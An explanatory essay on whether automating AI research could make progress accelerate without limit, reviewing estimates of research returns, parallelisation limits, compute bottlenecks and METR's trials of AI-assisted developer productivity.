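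To separate the two parameters, researchers need a good measure of research effort and data from periods when it changed abruptly. Little such data exists for AI, and the values in use differ widely. MacAskill and Moorhouse use 0.75 for the economy as a whole, many theorists rule out anything above 1, and Chan and colleagues use estimates for three fields of AI research that average 1.40. A value of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the speed of progress by 2.6, so researchers would help one another far more than they get in one another's way. This is hard to believe at large scale. More likely, something else, such as the computation available for experiments, grew along with the number of researchers and raised the estimate.

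λ may also vary with the size of the workforce. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility that a growing workforce of AI researchers could start with the tasks that are easiest to divide, so each further task would be harder to divide than the last. Chan and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue the other side. They suggest that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if today's companies had a tenth as many researchers. That suggests λ is well above zero for workforces smaller than today's, but it is weaker evidence about a workforce a thousand times larger.

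Trammell proposes a direct experiment in which increasingly large groups of AI agents work on a defined problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed period. The choice of scale would matter here too. If the record starts at 80 seconds, and ten agents reduce it to 40 while 100 agents reduce it to 20, the larger group has saved 1.5 times as many seconds but achieved twice as many halvings. Trammell also warns that the experiment must separate the limits of parallel work from the growing difficulty of further progress. Comparing how long each group takes to reach the same record would deal with both problems, as it did in the search example.

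### Trammell's ceiling on parallel work

Every value of λ above zero implies that adding enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. If λ is 0.75, multiplying the staff by two million would compress a year of progress into ten minutes. Trammell considers this implausible and gives the example of a team trying to raise productivity at a robot factory. Adding any number of today's engineers with today's tools would not double productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, carry them out and test them, probably several times over.

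Trammell develops the argument formally in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* (July 2026). The theory adds another input to research, called parallelization technology, which is whatever allows people or AI systems to divide work, do it at the same time and combine the results. Examples include a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory at once, and Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. The useful amount of research effort is then the smaller of the effort available and the effort that current parallelization technology can absorb. Trammell thinks that in the past the available effort was usually smaller, which would explain why historical data contain so little evidence about how much effort could be absorbed.

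Progress after automation depends on how fast this ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the standard forecast is unchanged. If it rises more slowly than the supply but faster than the technology improves, progress still accelerates without limit, but less quickly. If it rises only fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, automation can raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

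In the forecast by Chan and colleagues, each doubling of software quality doubles the research workforce, and the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months. Suppose instead that the ceiling limits research from the start and rises by only 74% with each doubling. If everything else stays the same, including the first doubling time of 4.5 months, the tenfold increase takes about 55 months. If the ceiling rises by less than about 65% per doubling, progress slows down, which is the same tipping point as in the original forecast.

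Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises or how far above today's workforce it lies. Trammell expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, since new copies can start with identical knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs. This could raise the ceiling a lot at once, perhaps enough for the first thousandfold increase in staff. The argument is therefore stronger against forecasts of unlimited acceleration than against forecasts of large but finite acceleration. Trammell concludes only that the ceiling could delay or prevent an explosion, and still expects automated research to speed up innovation greatly.

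### More copies, faster copies and better copies

Better software can enlarge a company's research workforce by letting it run more copies of a model, run each copy faster, or run a more capable model. λ applies most naturally to the first of these, running more copies.

Extra copies face all the obstacles to parallel work. If λ is 0.75, ten times as many copies make progress 5.6 times as fast. Faster copies avoid duplication, because a team that thinks ten times as fast can follow the same plan in the same order. But they still have to wait for experiments. If thinking takes up half of a project's time and experiments the other half, thinking ten times as fast finishes the project only 1.8 times as fast. (Doubling a model's speed may also cost more than twice the computation, so a company can't freely trade copies for speed.)

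More capable copies are the hardest to fit into the standard growth equation. It measures research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

In the random-draw example, the number of weak researchers needed to match one strong researcher can grow quickly as the gap in idea quality widens. Suppose idea quality follows an exponential distribution, and a strong researcher's average idea is five times as good as a weak researcher's. It then takes 83 weak researchers, with one idea each, for their best idea to be as good on average as the strong researcher's single idea. If the strong researcher's average idea is ten times as good, it takes over 12,000.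 If some ideas are beyond the weaker researchers, no number of them can produce those ideas.

One reply is that the number of researchers in the equation doesn't have to be a real headcount. A forecaster can estimate how many extra average researchers would speed up progress as much as making everyone slightly better, and apply the same conversion to each further improvement. Suppose that one step up in ability has the same effect as tripling the staff, which makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Ten such steps then correspond to about 59,000 times the staff and make progress about 58 times as fast. The forecast assumes that each step up in ability speeds up progress by the same factor as the first, but not that 59,000 times as many average researchers would really achieve this speed-up.

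Cunningham and colleagues convert capability into copies by modelling effective AI labour as the computation spent on running models multiplied by a power of the models' capability. Estimates from an earlier study of the trade-off between training and running models imply that a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index is equivalent to running about 16% to 35% more copies. One copy of Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 24 points higher than GPT-5, would then be equivalent to between 37 and 1,300 copies of GPT-5. The range is wide because small differences in the exponent compound. The estimate also combines two studies of different tasks and model generations, and it assumes that each index point adds the same percentage of extra labour, which nobody has established.

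The objection can also favour faster progress, because a system more capable than any human might easily find many ideas that were practically out of reach for everyone before it. Data on human researchers would then understate what it could do. Another reason the gains from adding copies could be smaller than expected is that copies of one model tend to share blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Companies may eventually be able to train teams of AI researchers that are more varied than any human team, but for now the copies are much less varied.

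### Can labour replace experiments?

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace experimental computation with labour. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which companies increase computation per researcher when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computation. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are good substitutes.

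The next table shows how much research effort rises when labour grows and computation doesn't, assuming that both inputs matter equally at the start and that λ is 1.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | No limit |
| 0.89 | 2.9 times | 16 times | 325 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
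| 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain |

Whitfill and Wu collected data on wages, staff numbers, computation and its price for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Computation became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per researcher. In their baseline model, where research combines labour with raw computation, they estimated σ at 2.58.

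Their second model replaces computation with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the scale of its largest models. As those models grow, each such experiment needs more computation, so its price rises faster than wages even though each unit of computation gets cheaper. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative value makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments. The same companies and years therefore support opposite forecasts, depending on whether computation or large experiments are the right unit of input.

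Small experiments that predict large-scale results would ease this constraint. If a company can learn as much from an experiment at a thousandth of the full scale, it can run a thousand times as many. But a constant advantage of this kind doesn't change σ. AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments for the number of useful experiments to keep growing.

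The data are weak for both models. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed that it was always one third of training computation, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments used 90% of research and development computation and final training runs used 10%. A constant error in the ratio would not affect σ, but changes in the ratio over time would. Such changes could be especially damaging to the second model, because assuming a fixed ratio implies that the number of large experiments never changed.

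The baseline estimate of 2.58 also depends on how the price of computation is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it differently, σ fell to 0.89. They describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but this estimate is below 1, not above it, though the difference from 1 is not statistically clear. The table shows that the difference between 0.89 and 1 matters less for a thousandfold increase in labour than for the theoretical limit. Cunningham and colleagues regard the findings as inconclusive and suggest that companies randomly vary how much labour and computation teams get, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computation, or both.

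### A country of geniuses with bottlenecks

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI systems working in parallel at 10 to 100 times human speed. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks how much such a workforce would speed up research if it could do only some of the tasks. (The paper is also a chapter in a 2026 book on transformative AI.)

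In the model, the speed of progress depends on an average of the output of every research task, and the kind of average determines how severe the bottlenecks are. In an ordinary average, very high output on one task makes up for low output on another. In a harmonic average, which is the reciprocal of the average of reciprocals, the tasks with the lowest output have the most influence. If two equally important tasks each have an output of 1, raising one task's output to infinity raises the harmonic average only to 2. Amdahl's law has the same form and corresponds to a σ of 0.5 between tasks.

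If machines of all kinds account for a third of a research budget and become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, research runs only 2.25 times as fast. It speeds up by a factor of 1.5 because the machines' tasks no longer delay it, and by another factor of 1.5 because their budget moves to the remaining tasks. If AI does only half of the machине tasks, and microscopes and particle accelerators do the rest, infinitely productive AI makes research at most 1.44 times as fast.

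Taking over human tasks makes a much bigger difference. If machines are infinitely good at everything they do, the maximum speed-up depends on the share of today's human tasks that they take over:

| Human research tasks taken over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

A tenfold acceleration therefore requires AI to take over slightly more than half of the human tasks, however many geniuses are available. Beyond that point, the intelligence required falls quickly as AI automates more tasks. AI must become roughly 100 times as productive if it automates 60% of the tasks, but only about ten times as productive if it automates 80%.

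Some evidence supports the harmonic average. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019) studied teams in hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found bottlenecks in all of them, with the median field close to the harmonic case. But they measured how the abilities of different team members combine, and AI systems may combine with people differently. Benjamin Jones adds that computers now perform statistical calculations in a minute that would take a person a lifetime, yet economics has not sped up comparably. This is good evidence that speeding up a few tasks has limited effects, but weaker evidence about AI that could take over most tasks or reorganise research so that the slow tasks become less necessary.

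The choice of output measure also determines which average is appropriate. A test score is an ordinary average because a right answer to one question makes up for a wrong answer to another, but a rocket fails if one critical part fails. Benjamin Jones discusses PaperBench, a test in which AI systems try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, divided into 8,316 tasks that researchers can grade separately. Counted task by task, the best system in the original study completed 21% of the work, but a harmonic average would be zero if even one necessary task had no output.

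The limits also differ between fields. Pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, so AI might speed them up enormously, while drug development and particle physics depend on physical experiments. AI research has few physical experiments, but its computational experiments still need chips and time. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates don't settle how tightly these experiments limit progress.

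## Estimates of the returns to AI research and how they depend on the measure

Published central estimates of *r*, the returns to research effort, range from about 0.8 to 4. Progress speeds up when *r* is above 1, and the estimates fall on both sides of that threshold. Each compares the growth of an output measure with the growth of a research input, and changing either measure can move *r* across the threshold.

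### Eth and Davidson's range

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assembled existing measurements. For efficiency growth, they gave most weight to language models. The computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance had halved about every 8 months, and the cost of running one had halved about every 3.6 months. Because the first figure probably understates software progress and the second overstates it, they chose a value in between and assumed that training and inference efficiency both double about every 6 months.

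Eth and Davidson's main evidence on *r* is an analysis of image recognition by Epoch AI, which used the number of researchers in the field as the input. The median estimate was 1.4, with a 90% interval of 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central estimates for related fields ranged from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. As a rough check from outside AI, Eth and Davidson compared the 28% annual improvement in the typical family of computer algorithms on large problems with the growth of about 7% a year in American employment and degrees in computing, which gives an *r* of about 4.

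They then adjusted their estimate of *r*. Better training methods combine with later improvements, such as fine-tuning, which could raise *r* by up to a factor of two. Counting new abilities as well as efficiency could double it again. After these adjustments, their best guess was 1 to 4. But past progress took place while computing power was growing quickly, so they lowered the range to 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of hardware. All these adjustments are judgements, and they are large enough to change whether the estimate of *r* is above 1.

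Values of *r* within the final range imply very different futures. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month and λ, the duplication parameter, is 1. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so software doubles three times in seven months and a fourth doubling takes eight more. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, and the software level in the model becomes infinite in under three and a half months. Eth and Davidson expect physical limits to push *r* down to zero eventually, but see no reason for those limits to lie just above human ability.

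### Ho and Whitfill's three fields

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made new estimates in November 2025, in one of the newsletters collected in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. They fitted the standard growth equation to computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which systems learn by trial and error) and language models. They used efficiency as the measure of output and the number of distinct authors who had published in each field as the measure of research labour.

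The central estimates of *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate is 1.26 for computer vision (90% interval 0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (1.07 to 3.21). Reinforcement learning has the widest interval, 0.38 to 2.71. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

Ho and Whitfill themselves argue that the data are too weak to settle the question. Ideas move between fields, so the number of authors in one field is a poor measure of the work behind its progress. For example, language models use residual connections, a way of linking layers that owes much to computer vision. Counting only language researchers leaves out this work, but adding everyone in computer vision includes much work that never helped language models. If the missing research grew more slowly than the research they counted, the true *r* is higher than their estimate. For research output, they had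 only an average rate of improvement, so they had to assume a constant pace.

They also tried a different measure of research input for language models, based on OpenAI's staff and spending on computation since late 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on computation about 3.7-fold. With a weight of two thirds on computation, research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, while training efficiency grew about threefold. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of input growth gives an *r* of about 0.96. Measuring input by a company's resources instead of the number of authors cuts the estimate for language models in half and moves it below the threshold.

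Holding hardware fixed has an even larger effect. If labour accounts for one third of research input and computation for two thirds, doubling labour alone raises research input by only 26%. Every estimate of *r* then falls by two thirds, to 0.42 for computer vision and 0.63 for language models. This correction assumes that a fixed stock of chips supports a fixed amount of experimentation. Eth and Davidson point out that better software also reduces the computation each experiment needs. If the number of useful experiments grows in proportion to software quality, the correction disappears. But if experiments must grow with the largest training runs, the efficiency gains make those runs bigger too, and the shortage of computation remains.

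Ho and Whitfill also doubt the growth equation itself. Economists developed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour by orders of magnitude within a few years. The estimate of *r* also depends on which output is measured. Intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, so using it as the output instead would lower *r*. But extra intelligence might help research far more than extra copies of an AI, which would raise *r*.

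They propose experiments instead of more statistical analysis of existing data. One would measure how much software progress comes from better training data and how much from better algorithms. Another would give researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare what they discover. A third would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The comparison of LSTMs and Transformers by Gundlach and colleagues is an experiment of the third kind, but at small scale. Testing a method at the scale of the leading models requires as much computation as training one, which few organisations can afford.

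### A duplication parameter above 1

Ho and Whitfill's estimates for the three fields average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, the idea-difficulty parameter. Chan and colleagues use both values in their forecast, although theory usually caps λ at 1.

A rough calculation supports the suspicion that growing computation inflated the estimate. Suppose that the speed of progress depends on labour with an exponent of 0.33 and on computation with an exponent of 0.67, so that doubling both doubles the speed. At OpenAI, spending on computation grew about 1.53 times as fast as staff on a logarithmic scale. Attributing all progress to labour would therefore give a λ of 0.33 + 0.67 × 1.53, or about 1.36. The match with 1.40 is partly luck, since the growth rates come from one company and the estimates from three research fields. But the calculation shows that growing computation could produce a λ above 1 without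 researchers making one another more productive. With a fixed stock of chips, λ would be only 0.33, and if β stayed at 1.01, *r* would also be about 0.33.

The data may also be too steady to separate λ from β, in which case a λ of 1 with a β of 0.72 would fit about as well and leave *r* unchanged. Either way, the estimate of 1.40 is not good evidence about what a sudden increase in AI researchers would do.

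### Training efficiency and inference efficiency

These estimates of *r* mostly use training efficiency as the measure of output, but the size of an AI workforce depends on inference efficiency, a mismatch that would remain even with a perfect measure of input.

Image recognition is a rare case where researchers measured efficiency gains in both training and running AI systems. OpenAI found that the computation needed to run a system of fixed quality halved every 15 months between 2012 and 2017, close to the 16 months for training. The similarity is reassuring, but those systems were tiny by today's standards, and companies now have more ways to trade one kind of efficiency for the other.

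A company can use better training methods to make an existing model cheaper or to build a more capable one. Forethought gives GPT-3.5 Turbo as an example of the first and GPT-4 as an example of the second. For the second, a forecaster needs the conversion exponent η, which nobody has estimated directly.

Cunningham and colleagues extend their model to track training efficiency and inference efficiency separately. The first makes AI models more capable, and the second lets the company run more of them. Both effects speed up research into both kinds of efficiency. Their contributions add up, so improvements in inference could start an acceleration that training efficiency alone would not sustain. Cunningham and colleagues think the contribution from inference efficiency is weak at present, because AI agents working on the NanoGPT speedrun quickly run out of improvements as they use more computation.

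Growth in computing power causes a further problem. Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show how far the value of an algorithm can depend on the scale of training:

C = min(A, T) × T

*C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms, and *T* is training computation. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* from 100 to 1,000 does not increase capability further until the company gets more computation. An estimate of *r* from a period when *T* kept growing would not reflect this ceiling.

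But researchers may have concentrated on algorithms for large training runs because they expected computing power to grow. If the number of chips were fixed, they would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do.

### Tadepalli's efficiency return

Tadepalli estimates two returns, one to efficiency and one to capability (the share of research tasks AI can do). Both must exceed 1 for an explosion, which is a stricter condition than in the extended model of Cunningham and colleagues, where strength in one area can offset weakness in another.

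Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold a year after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, a growth rate of 0.86 in natural logarithms. Tadepalli's pooled estimate of efficiency growth is 2.5-fold a year, or 0.92. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives an efficiency return of 1.07.

The table applies the same labour growth to each individual estimate of efficiency. The last row uses a figure from Ho, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that covers every stage of software development, including improvements after the main training run.

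| Estimate of efficiency growth | Gain per year | Implied return |
|---|---|---|
| Training, scale-independent changes only | 1.09 times | 0.1 |
| Training, image recognition | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
| Training, language models up to 2023 | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
| Inference, from prices after removing hardware gains | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
| All stages of software, Ho (2026) | 10 times | 2.7 |

Tadepalli's average gives a weight of one sixth to the first row, which is a lower bound. Dropping that row and keeping the relative weights of the others would raise the return from 1.07 to 1.26. Counting the computation used for experiments as a research input would lower it to 0.80. Both choices are defensible, so we can't tell from the data whether the return is above or below 1.

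### From time horizons to a share of tasks

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a list of all AI research tasks with a record of which ones AI can do. Tadepalli infers the share from METR's time horizons. The method uses the time a human expert needs as the measure of a task's difficulty. It assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, and it counts each task in proportion to the hours it takes. Above four hours, the share of work in longer tasks falls as a power of their length:

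1 − α = F₀ (h/h₀)^(−k)

Here α is the share of work AI can do, *h* is its horizon, h₀ is four hours, and F₀ is the share of work in tasks longer than four hours. Tadepalli estimates *k* at 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before, whether the horizon rises from 4 hours to 8 or from 400 to 800.

Horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to software and the rest to larger training runs. On fixed hardware, the horizon would therefore double about every nine months, and the human-only share would shrink by about 69% a year.

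For σ, the substitutability of research tasks, Tadepalli takes a value of 0.61 from an existing model of AI and economic growth, since nobody has estimated it for AI research. The capability return is then:

(k × software share × horizon growth) / ((1 − σ) × labour growth)

The result is 3.45, which looks well above 1. Even if tasks could not substitute for one another at all, it would be about 1.35.

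This method doesn't require equal differences in hours to represent equal differences in capability. If difficulty were the square of human time, horizons would grow twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, but *k* would be half as large, and the share of automated work would stay the same. The method does require METR's tasks to have the same distribution of lengths as real research tasks.

The forecast relies mostly on the power law, for which there is little evidence. Only 15 of the 96 tasks in the sample are longer than four hours, and the longest measured task took people 18.5 hours. Leading models already have horizons of about that length, so the forecast depends on tasks longer than any in the data. The estimate of *k* also rises from 0.52 for tasks above one hour to 0.73 for tasks above two hours, which suggests that a single power law does not describe the whole range. With a *k* of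 0.52, the capability return falls to about 1.4.

The formula also seems to overstate how much research AI can do today. Tasks longer than four hours make up 74% of the work in METR's suite, so by the formula a model with a 16-hour horizon should be able to do about 88% of AI research. But according to Anthropic figures quoted by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The remaining share therefore shrank at a rate of about half per year. Using that rate in place of Tadepalli's, with everything else unchanged, gives a capability return of about 0.96 instead of 3.45. Five months at one company are weak evidence, and working with little supervision is a stricter standard than succeeding half the time, but these figures still make the 3.45 estimate less secure.

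Some tasks may also resist automation for reasons other than length. Suppose that AI never learns to do 5% of research work, such as choosing what to study. With a σ of 0.61, unlimited AI labour on the other 95% would then raise research capacity to about 2,200 times what the human researchers could achieve alone. In this model, research could therefore accelerate enormously, but not forever.

### An explosion in half of the simulations

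To account for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of the six inputs from ranges meant to cover the published evidence. In 56% of the draws the efficiency return exceeded 1, and in 85% the capability return did. Both exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, and these are the draws that produce an explosion. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency did not. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the share depends on the chosen ranges and the model leaves out computation for experiments.

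Learning the true rate of efficiency growth would, on average, remove 45% of the variance in whether an explosion occurs. Learning the other five inputs together would remove 24%, and the rest depends on how efficiency growth combines with them.

Efficiency growth matters so much because its range is wide and its return is close to the threshold. The 95% interval runs from 0.42 to 2.02 on the logarithmic scale, or from about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year, and a small change from the central value can reverse the outcome. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The inputs to the capability return are also uncertain, but across their range that return usually stays above 1.

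The simulation probably understates how uncertain efficiency growth is. Tadepalli sets the width of the range by averaging the error margins of the four sources, which ignores how far the sources disagree. The lowest source estimate, 0.09, is far below the range, and Ho's tenfold figure, 2.30, is above it. The periods also differ, since the labour data start in late 2022 and the inference data start in April 2024.

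### What companies could measure

Cunningham and colleagues, who first released their paper in July 2026, break the feedback into three quantities that companies could measure. Progress accelerates without further growth in hardware or human labour if their product exceeds 1:

(returns to research) × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of efficiency) > 1

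They estimate the returns to research by dividing threefold yearly growth in efficiency by threefold yearly growth in research inputs, which gives 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by about 4.5 points when training computation doubles, or 6.5 points per unit of its natural logarithm. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect. Each index point must then increase research effort by about 1/6.5, or 15%, for progress to accelerate.

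Cunningham and colleagues estimate the current productivity gain per index point from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, this is about 9% per point, which falls short of 15%. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, but that the gain per point is rising.

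Changing the unit of the index would not affect this comparison, as long as both figures cover the same part of the scale. But the 9% is an average over 16 points, and the latest points could be worth much more than the earlier ones.

The conclusion also depends on the estimate of efficiency growth, as it does for Tadepalli. If efficiency grows tenfold, as Ho estimates, rather than threefold, the required gain falls from 15% to about 7% per point, and the present 9% would be enough. But if human labour accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in its productivity adds only 3% per point. METR (2026), in a note by two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration very loose and a first draft.

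Better data could narrow these ranges considerably. Public estimates of training computation have become unreliable for models released since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, preferably at several scales of training, so that others can separate general improvements from those that need more computation. They would also like randomised trials of how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity, and records of the share of technical advances that AI produces.

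Knowing which parts of the work AI improves would help, because the other parts limit the overall gain. If AI can improve a process that accounts for half the cost of training, even eliminating that cost would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts that end when the unimproved parts account for most of the cost.

Companies could also report how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI researchers. If a company spends efficiently, an input's share of the budget shows how much a 1% increase in that input adds to research effort. Total effort then grows at the average rate of the inputs, weighted by spending. An input with a small share can still matter if it grows quickly. If computation for internal AI coding made up 5% of research spending and kept growing 100-fold every six months, the pace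 OpenAI reported, it alone would add about 0.46 to the logarithmic growth rate of research effort, compared with a total of 1.1 in the calibration. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share of spending that goes to this computation at any company.

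## Measuring progress by the time or labour it saves

Every estimate of *r* uses the growth rate of some output measure, so the estimate can change when the measure does. Comparing how long two teams take to reach the same result, rather than how much each achieves in a year, avoids much of this problem. A team that takes five months is twice as fast as one that takes ten, whatever the result is worth.

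### Why rescaling leaves the ratio unchanged

Rescaling a measure doesn't change the dates a growth model predicts or the times recorded. If *h* is any strictly increasing function, a team's score *s* reaches a target *g* at the same moment as *h*(*s*) reaches *h*(*g*). The ratio of two teams' times therefore stays the same under any such rescaling.

Suppose two teams try to speed up a program that takes 600 seconds to run. After ten hours, Team A has cut the running time to 200 seconds. Team B reaches 200 seconds after five hours and 150 seconds after ten.

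| Measure of improvement | Team A after ten hours | Team B after ten hours | Ratio of improvements | Ratio of times to reach 200 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds saved | 400 | 450 | 1.13 | 2 |
| Halvings of the running time | 1.58 | 2 | 1.26 | 2 |
| Extra runs per hour | 12 | 18 | 1.5 | 2 |

Team B's lead is anywhere from 13% to 50% if we compare how far the teams got, but on all three measures it matched Team A's result in half the time. (Speedrun records are also times to a fixed result, but they show how long a model takes to train, not how long people worked to find the improvement.)

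The ratio still depends on the target. If both teams spend their first three hours reading the code, Team B may be no faster at reaching 500 seconds.

Averaging can also make the result depend on the choice of scale again. Suppose three people work separately and end at 100, 200 and 600 seconds. The mean of their results is 300 seconds, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 229 seconds, and a second group will reach those two targets at different times. The median avoids this problem because the same person is in the middle on every scale.

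### METR's trials with working developers

METR has measured how much AI helps experienced programmers by comparing how long tasks take with and without it. In its first trial, from February to June 2025, open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task, and the developers recorded how long they took. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI.

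A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools. Its 57 developers, ten of whom were also in the first trial, submitted more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) give the raw results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* but consider them unreliable. The last column of the table converts the change in time into a speed-up.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Speed-up |
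|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

Both intervals from the second trial include the possibility that AI made no difference. But the people and tasks in the trial had changed. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

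A trial can miss the speed-up from AI if developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take four hours each with or without AI, and the other two each take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. All ten would take 72 hours by hand and 36 with AI, a twofold speed-up. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the trial will show no speed-up.

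Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks that METR assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. METR (2026) therefore regards its estimates as probably a lower bound. Only a minority of developers and tasks seem to have dropped out, which limits the error, but the developers who did may be the ones who benefit most from AI. The problem also grows as AI improves, so such a trial could find a smaller benefit because the true benefit had increased.

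### Several agents at once

In the second trial, developers increasingly used AI agents that work on their own for a while. Some did an unrelated task while they waited, which made it hard for them to say how long each task had taken.

The attention a task needs is a better measure of labour saved than the time it takes to finish. A developer might give three tasks to three agents, where each task takes an hour to finish but needs only 20 minutes of the developer's attention. Each would also take an hour by hand, so if the developer records an hour per task, AI appears to save no time. Recording 20 minutes gives a speed-up of 3, which matches the three tasks finished in that hour. Elapsed time still matters when a later step has to wait for the result.

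Comparing times is also of little use if the quality of the work differs. Some developers said that the quality of their code, or the amount of testing and documentation they added, depended on whether they had used AI. Code that passes automatic tests can also vary in quality. METR's list of research notes, *Notas de investigación*, summarises a finding that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written code changes that pass the tests in a popular benchmark.

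### When AI changes which tasks people do

Even a perfect trial on fixed tasks could miss part of the benefit, because people choose different work once some of it becomes cheap. METR (2026) distinguishes three speed-ups and gives reasons to expect this order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

"Uplift" is the productivity gain from AI. Old tasks are those that fill a typical day before AI is available, and new tasks are those that fill a typical day afterwards, whether or not they use AI.

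Suppose a programmer used to spend one hour of an eight-hour day drawing charts. AI makes drawing charts ten times as fast and speeds up nothing else. The old day's work now takes 7.1 hours, so the uplift on old tasks is 1.13. But the programmer now spends four hours a day on charts, which would have taken 40 hours without AI, and four hours on other work. The new day's tasks would have taken 44 hours without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 5.5.

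If we measure the gain in value by how many hours of unassisted work would be worth as much as the new day, it lies between these figures. It is at least 1.13 because the programmer could have kept the old mix of tasks but preferred the new one. It is at most 5.5 because someone with 44 unassisted hours could have done the same work, but would probably have spent the time on something more useful than 40 hours of charts.

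Many reports of time saved are hard to interpret, because a claim that AI did a week's work in a day may be accurate even if nobody would have spent a week on that work without AI.

### Asking people how much faster they are

Surveys can cover the whole working day and don't require anyone to give up AI. METR surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI in early 2026, and summarises the median self-reported gain in the value of their work as between 1.4 and 2 times. The workers expected the gain to grow.

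That range is higher than either estimate from the second trial, but the two are not directly comparable, because the trial measured time on tasks that developers were willing to do by hand, while the survey question was about value. In its explanation of the survey, METR (2026) calls such evidence "flawed but useful". The main flaw is that people have trouble answering complex quantitative questions accurately, and METR's first developer trial had already found self-reported speed-ups to be quite unreliable. In its criticism of a staff survey at Anthropic, METR (2026) raises similar doubts and also objects to the sample size and framing.

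Respondents have to imagine how the same months would have gone without AI, which becomes harder the longer they have worked with it. If they are asked about value, they also need a ratio scale of value to answer "twice as valuable", and different people will probably invent different scales.

### METR's fixed-task pilot

After the second trial, METR considered several new designs. It could run shorter, better-paid experiments or give everyone the same task. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

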